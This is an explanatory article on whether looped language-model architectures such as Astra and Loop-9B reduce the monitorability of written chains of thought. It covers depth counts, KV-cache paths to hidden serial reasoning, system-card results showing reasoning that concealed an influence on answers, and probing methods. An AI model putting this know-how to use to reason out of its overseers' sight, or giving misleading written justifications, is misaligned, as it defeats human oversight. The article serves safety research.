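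When a plan takes more steps than a model's layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. A loop increases the number of steps the layers can perform, so the model can take some steps in its hidden states that it would otherwise have written out. Its text may then become shorter and leave out something the monitor needed.

There is good evidence that shorter reasoning text is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitorability improves as chains of thought get longer, and that monitors limited to actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. It is less certain that looping makes the text shorter. Z.ai's looped 30-billion-parameter model wrote somewhat less than the unlooped version, but the looped model's additional training may partly explain this.

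Some critics thought OpenAI had already gone too far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

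Others were more worried about later models. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said he didn't know whether the technique made Astra much harder to monitor, but warned that OpenAI could increase the recurrence enormously and destroy monitorability, according to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. Several experts told Kahn that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said the danger would remain even if OpenAI went no further.

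### The replies from Pachocki and Raschka

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the day before Astra's release. He wrote that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

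Fourteen months earlier, Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed a warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. According to TNW, the paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and take it into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

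Pachocki's figure suggests that Astra isn't dramatically deeper than models that companies already know how to monitor, but it doesn't show how much Astra can work out without writing. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers. Raschka points out that the figure doesn't confirm a loop either, because OpenAI could have reached twice the depth with ordinary layers. Twice the depth may also allow much more than twice the unwritten reasoning. In Merrill and Sabharwal's route-finding method, for example, each added pass doubles the length of the routes a model can check.

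Raschka doubts that looping does much to hide a model's reasoning. He argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. In his example, a model looks for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. It tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and then finds 3 and 7. A better model might start with 3 and 7, and its shorter text would hide nothing important. Raschka also compares two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna needs about 80% more tokens for similar results, but he doesn't think anyone is seriously worried that Sol is much less interpretable.

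Raschka shows that short reasoning is weak evidence of a loop. This does less to answer the worry about oversight, because shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to read, whatever the cause. Raschka adds that written reasoning was never guaranteed to describe everything that happens inside a model. He thinks looped models would be a real concern if they produced misleading reasoning more often than ordinary ones, but he sees no strong evidence that they do.

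### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra's monitorability with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, the model does a task and a monitor then answers a question about what it did. In some tests, the task includes a hint, and the monitor must say whether it influenced the answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must say which steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor must predict something about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

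In its basic form, the score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains |
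| Actions and final outputs | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote equally long chains. This is consistent with Raschka's explanation, but also with the loop having replaced some of the written reasoning.

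In two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when their chains were equally long, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. One test changed a medical question in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change, so a monitor reading it would have trouble detecting the influence. However, some of Astra's final answers mentioned such influences more often than Sol's did, which partly explains the improvement in the second row.

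The largest measured change was in Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave it competition maths problems to solve in a single forward pass. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

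Models' ability to complete tasks without written reasoning had been growing slowly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that their time horizons on such tasks doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Most of the progress since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning. The difference between Sol and Astra is 3.1 doublings, or two to three years of progress at that pace. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but the jump looks unusually large.

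Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 warning, now works at OpenAI and attributes the drop in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence". *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes Korbak, argues that the decline is too large for that explanation alone. Its author would have expected a horizon of five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability. A loop could explain the rest of the decline, but so could changes in training or prior exposure to the problems.

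OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's improved ability to control the wording of its chain of thought when asked. That ability grew during reinforcement learning. The architecture presumably stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the growth by itself, although it could make such control easier to learn. OpenAI doesn't make the same claim about the jump in unwritten maths. It told Axios that it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning, but that doesn't explain why Astra does.

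Researchers can't determine the cause from the system card because Astra and Sol differ in several ways. For example, OpenAI changed the training data and the grading during reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of a loop, researchers would need to compare two versions of Astra that received the same training and differed only in the number of passes, and the system card doesn't include that comparison.

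### How deep is Loop-9B?

Loop-9B's architecture is public, so the critics' argument is easier to assess than it is for Astra. The loop lets the model take more steps before each token, but the resulting 56 layer runs aren't unusual. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 64 layers on its model page for Qwen3.8-27B, the ordinary model SenseTime compares Loop-9B with.

| | Loop-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
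| Stored layers | 32 | 64 |
| Layer runs per forward pass | 56 | 64 |
| Full-attention runs per forward pass | 14 | 16 |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Writes out its reasoning by default | Yes | Yes |

Qwen3.8-27B is deeper and wider than Loop-9B. If the number of steps between written tokens is what matters, it gives a monitor more reason for concern. The loop makes a small model about as deep as a medium-sized one, but no deeper than ordinary models already are.

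Depth is only a rough guide to how well a model can reason without writing out its steps, because two models with the same number of layer runs can learn to use them differently. Looping sometimes makes repeated steps easier to learn, but in Zhu and colleagues' nested-arithmetic test, two passes gave almost none of the advantage that four did. There is therefore little sign that a two-pass loop makes a model unusually good at unwritten reasoning.

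Loop-9B still has to write text when a problem takes many steps. With a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, it can perform up to 56,000 layer runs in sequence. The loop accounts for 24,000 of these, but the model has to produce a readable token after every 56 runs. Switching thinking mode off removes this text. That setting affects what a monitor can read far more than the second pass does, and Qwen3.8-27B has the same setting.

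### A fixed loop and a longer or variable one

A model with Loop-9B's layers and *p* passes would perform 8 + 24*p* layer runs per token:

| Passes | Layer runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 80 |
| 4 | 104 |
| 10 | 248 |
| 100 | 2,408 |

With three passes, the model would already be deeper than Qwen3.8-27B. Existing research models go much deeper. The larger version of Ouro performs 192 layer runs in its usual four passes, and Huginn performs 260 when a user sets it to 64 passes. A long loop might let a model do work in hidden states that would otherwise take many written tokens.

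Shlegeris worries that a developer could increase the number of passes whenever competition made it worthwhile. A developer would have to retrain Loop-9B to do this, because the released weights suit only two passes. SenseTime and others also found only small gains from extra passes, so companies have little reason to build loops of 100 passes, though a better training method could change that.

SenseTime plans to vary the number of passes in future models, which would make their depth harder to know in advance. A monitor would need to know the maximum as well as the average, since a model that averages two passes might use 20 on the few tokens where it makes an important decision. However, the software could record the number of passes for every token. A monitor could then use unusually high counts to find where the model had done extra work, though not to learn what that work was.

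How a looped model stores its KV cache may matter even more than the number of passes. Loop-9B very probably keeps a separate cache for each pass, so the first pass on a new token can use only what earlier tokens produced on their first pass. Results from the second pass can reach the next token's first pass only through the token the model has written. The limit of 56 layer runs between written tokens therefore holds however long the text gets.

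The limit would disappear if the model kept only the second pass's entries and used them for both passes. The first pass on each new token could then pick up results from the previous token's second pass and develop them further. Each token would add 24 layer runs to the hidden chain. Over 100 tokens, the chain could reach

56 + 99 × 24 = 2,432 layer runs

The intermediate results wouldn't have to appear in the text. Ouro's developers found that the model can write with only the last pass's entries, so Ouro has a path of this kind, although the finding doesn't show that the model uses it. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reads what the first pass stored, but the first never reads what the second stored, so the model's limit stays at 106 layer runs.

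Linear-attention layers complicate the count because each one updates, at every token, a running summary that isn't written out as text. These updates are linear steps, which can do much less than a full layer. They are also not a reason to single out Loop-9B, since three-quarters of Qwen3.8-27B's layers work the same way.

Pachocki's statement doesn't specify whether OpenAI measured depth for one token or over a whole text. Google DeepMind introduced a more precise term, opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a concrete measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model could do without writing it out. In a companion proposal, Redwood Research asks companies to let outside evaluators verify this depth for all their near-frontier models, including prototypes used only internally. Evaluators could rely on employee interviews, with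 whistleblower protections, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their designs. Anyone can calculate Loop-9B's depth from its published settings and code.

### Reading the hidden states between passes

If a loop moves reasoning out of the text, researchers could read the hidden states instead. The end of each pass is an obvious place to look, because the same block produces a new version of each hidden state there.

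In 2025, Geiping and colleagues plotted how Huginn's hidden states change from pass to pass. Many tokens settled on a nearly fixed state. Others, including numbers in maths problems, kept moving in regular orbits, but a monitor couldn't tell from an orbit what the model was calculating.

Researchers can also convert the hidden state into a word after each pass, using the layers and output head that normally come after the loop. This works best in models trained with different numbers of passes. Ouro's MMLU scores after two and three passes show that its intermediate states already contain usable answers, so a monitor could mark where another pass changes the answer. But a single word reveals much less than a written explanation. If the answer to "13 times 7 equals" changed from 81 to 91, the change would show that the later pass had corrected the answer, but not how.

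A 2026 experiment shows how easily such readings can mislead. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model of 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Fatima then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in hidden states, at every depth of the loop. The probes scored a perfect 1.0 on AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates two groups, with 0.5 being chance.

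When Fatima checked the controls, she found that probes on the model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes that saw only the input embeddings. A single yes-or-no feature recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The probes could have succeeded just by recognising the leak, so their scores don't show that they had found the model's reasoning about it. The model was tiny compared with Loop-9B, but anyone who probes a larger model needs the same controls.

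Loop-9B's open weights let outsiders try all of these methods. They could take the hidden state after the first pass, skip the second, and run the four closing layers and the output head. SenseTime didn't train the model to answer at that point, so its output might be poor. But DFlash2 uses the hidden states from the end of each pass to guess the next tokens, so a small trained network can extract at least some information from them.

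Researchers can also test whether the second pass uses a particular piece of information. They could run the model on "13 times 7 equals" and "13 times 8 equals", then copy the hidden state of "equals" after the first pass from the "13 times 8" run into the "13 times 7" run. If the model then answered 104, the second pass would have relied on what the first pass stored there. If it still answered 91, the second pass might have retrieved the original numbers again through attention. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the computation and observes the effect.

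Outsiders can read Loop-9B's whole chain of thought. OpenAI hides most of Astra's from users and provides summaries instead, but up to 80% of these were missing in the UK institute's long simulated cybersecurity tests. With Loop-9B, researchers could add hints to questions, as OpenAI did, and see whether the written reasoning mentions them. They could also measure how well the model solves problems with thinking mode off.

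Comparing the results with Qwen3.5-9B's would be useful but wouldn't isolate the loop's effect, because Loop-9B has also had further training. Thinking Machines Lab's research model is better suited to that, since users can change its number of passes without changing its weights. Researchers could run it with three passes and then with five, and check whether it writes less, mentions hints less often or solves more problems without written reasoning. Its scores on most published tests barely differ between those two settings, so a change in its written reasoning would be hard to attribute to greater ability.
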